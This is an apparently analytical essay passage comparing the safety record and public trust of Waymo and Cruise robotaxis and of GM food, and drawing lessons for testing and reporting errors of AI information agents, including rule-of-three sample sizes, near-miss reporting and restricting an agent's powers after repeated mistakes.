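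For *Rise of the machines*, researchers read reports of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a typical driver to report. They attributed 89 of those to Waymo and 50 to Cruise, but could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because companies do not have to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily. The researchers described this method of reviewing crash reports as unsustainable as fleets grow.

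Crash counts that ignore mileage can overstate or understate risk. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled while its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

California imposed a new restriction on Waymo in November 2026 despite these results. Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November, and in a separate incident another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May, then gradually resumed them from late July (Sataua, 2026,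 *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The crash statistics and the ban are consistent. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether the cars are safe there. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but the cars repeated a mistake that Waymo had already tried to correct.

Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept its permission to drive on ordinary streets, where it provides over half a million rides a week. Waymo's openness may have helped, but the two cases differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. For example, Cruise's car had seriously injured someone, while Waymo's recent incidents caused no collisions.

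### Riders and non-riders

The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that 61% of U.S. drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, while 13% would trust one enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier. The consumer research firm J.D. Power has found that people who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident in the technology than the general public is.

People who already trust the cars are more likely to try them, so the gap does not prove that riding creates trust. Suppose 30% of a city's residents trust robotaxis, and half of that group takes a ride, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then 81% of riders and only 18% of non-riders trust the cars, even if riding changes no one's mind. Surveys of the same people before and after their first ride would better show whether riding affects trust.

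Comparing opinion within one city over time reduces this problem. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. The Cruise crash happened there between the two polls, so one company's failure did not permanently damage trust in the technology. Residents could see Waymo's cars every day, which may have made good performance more visible than Slovic assumes.

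People may still expect more of machines than of human drivers. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He added that companies could earn more trust by admitting limitations, including the cars' dependence on remote staff.

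Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks can be used to defend holding robotaxis to a stricter standard than human drivers. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it doesn't choose the risk. However, pedestrians don't choose the risk from human drivers either, so the distinction cannot justify keeping a more dangerous driver on the road.

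### Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

British shoppers bought genetically modified (GM) food before they rejected it. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins had clear labels, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. By 1999 the product was no longer on sale.

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food grew partly out of the "mad cow disease" crisis. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that British beef was safe, the British government acknowledged a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal brain disease in people. Shoppers then had less reason to believe officials who vouched for a new food. Later that year, American soya reached Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. The new crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects,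 and offered shoppers little in return for any risk. As opposition grew, supermarkets competed to remove GM ingredients, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that food did not need a special label just because it came from a GM crop, so most Americans ate it without noticing. GM varieties eventually covered more than 90% of the country's soya and maize land, but in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans said GM foods were worse for their health than other foods. American acceptance of GM food therefore largely meant eating it without approving of it, and many people use AI in the same way.

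When George Gaskell and colleagues compared Europeans and Americans in *Science* in 1999, Europeans did better on textbook questions about genetics, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they were more hostile to GM food. Europeans also trusted their regulators less and were more likely to hold alarming beliefs about GM food. Trust, labels, benefits and press coverage all differed between the continents, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

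Vermont's brief requirement to label GM food in 2016 was a better test of labels. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont compared with the rest of the country, although companies had warned that labels would frighten customers. The researchers suggested that labels gave people a sense of control. The evidence comes from one small state, but it counts against the idea that people accept a technology more readily if nobody mentions it.

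### How long a safety record takes to build

Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's 271 million miles may not be enough to show that its cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, a rate at least that low.

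The calculation uses the *rule of three*. If each mile or task has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. An evaluator who wants to show that an information agent makes harmful errors in fewer than one task in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error, and more if one occurs.

| Failures during the test | Miles needed to match human drivers' death rate | Tasks needed to show under 1 harmful error in 10,000 |
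| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 1 | 435 million | 47,000 |
| 2 | 578 million | 63,000 |
| 3 | 711 million | 78,000 |

Waymo is no longer in the first row if every death counts. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Few people would blame the Waymo, but an evaluator has to decide before the test whether such a crash counts as a failure. Serious injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the rule of three requires only about 14 million miles without one.

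RAND estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to cover that distance in about 16 months at its recent pace. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles at the end of March, and the fleet drove about 51 million more by the end of June.

A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an error. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to pass reliably therefore needs an agent far better than the standard, or a longer test that allows some errors.

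### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An information agent's errors can be harder to detect than a serious crash, which leaves damage, injuries and usually a police report. A traveller would not notice that an agent had missed a cheaper flight, for example. If reviewers caught only one harmful error in five, they would need 150,000 tasks with no detected error to show that the true rate is below one in 10,000, compared with 30,000 if they caught every error.

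An agent's work is also more varied than driving. If an agent does ten kinds of task, and its users want the same assurance for each, the evaluator needs 30,000 examples of each kind, or 300,000 in total. If reviewers miss four out of five errors, the evaluator needs 1.5 million.

Software updates can make earlier results obsolete. Reimer raised this objection to Waymo's statistics, since today's cars differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Agents may change even faster. After a small update, an evaluator can still use some of the old evidence, but needs some reason to think the new version makes no new mistakes.

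Errors in shared software are also correlated. Three cars running the same software may all misread a closed construction zone and enter it, whereas three human drivers would be unlikely to do so by coincidence. An agent's errors cluster in the same way. The rule of three assumes independent failures, so it can make an agent's record look more reassuring than it is if most of the tasks were alike.

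Agents are much easier to test than cars. Evaluators can run a new version through thousands of recorded or simulated tasks overnight, while a carmaker cannot repeat 275 million miles on public roads after each update. These tests are reliable only if the tasks resemble real use, and they can miss problems caused by a website redesign or a new kind of attack. Companies can also limit the damage from an agent's errors. A booking that the traveller can cancel without charge needs less proof of safety than a car travelling at 65 miles per hour.

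### Lessons for information agents

Near-miss reporting carries over well from aviation to information agents. If a traveller notices before paying that an agent has chosen the wrong week, and corrects it, nobody loses money, but the next traveller may be less careful. The agent's log can record exactly what happened, unlike many pilots' reports. Companies would probably share such cases more readily with a neutral body that could not fine them for an honest report. Logs of bookings and emails contain private information, so that body would also have to remove personal details, as NASA does.

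Error reports need to include the number of completed tasks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, relies mainly on press reports and cannot show how often agents fail. A company that publishes 500 errors in a million bookings may have a better agent than one that publishes five errors and no total. Without the totals, the more honest company would look worse, and others would have a reason not to report their errors.

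Disclosing failures promptly matters even more for agents than it did for Cruise. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, so regulators could learn from someone else that the car had dragged a pedestrian. When an agent sends a customer's data to the wrong supplier, the agent's owner may hold the only record. Giving outside evaluators access to such records could make failures harder to conceal, but a company that volunteers the facts also gives customers evidence about its intentions.

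The history of GM food suggests that people should be able to choose whether to deal with an agent, and should gain something if they do. A hotel guest who knows an agent is handling their complaint can ask for a person instead. If the guest finds out afterwards, the company has to defend the secrecy as well as the agent. Disclosure could make some people avoid a good agent, although the Vermont study suggests that companies may overestimate this risk.

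When Waymo's cars kept making mistakes in certain places, California stopped them from driving there and let them continue elsewhere. A travel company could likewise stop its agent from issuing refunds after repeated refund errors but still let it search for flights. Before restoring that power, the company would need evidence from refunds themselves, because successful flight searches would not show that the agent had stopped making the mistake.
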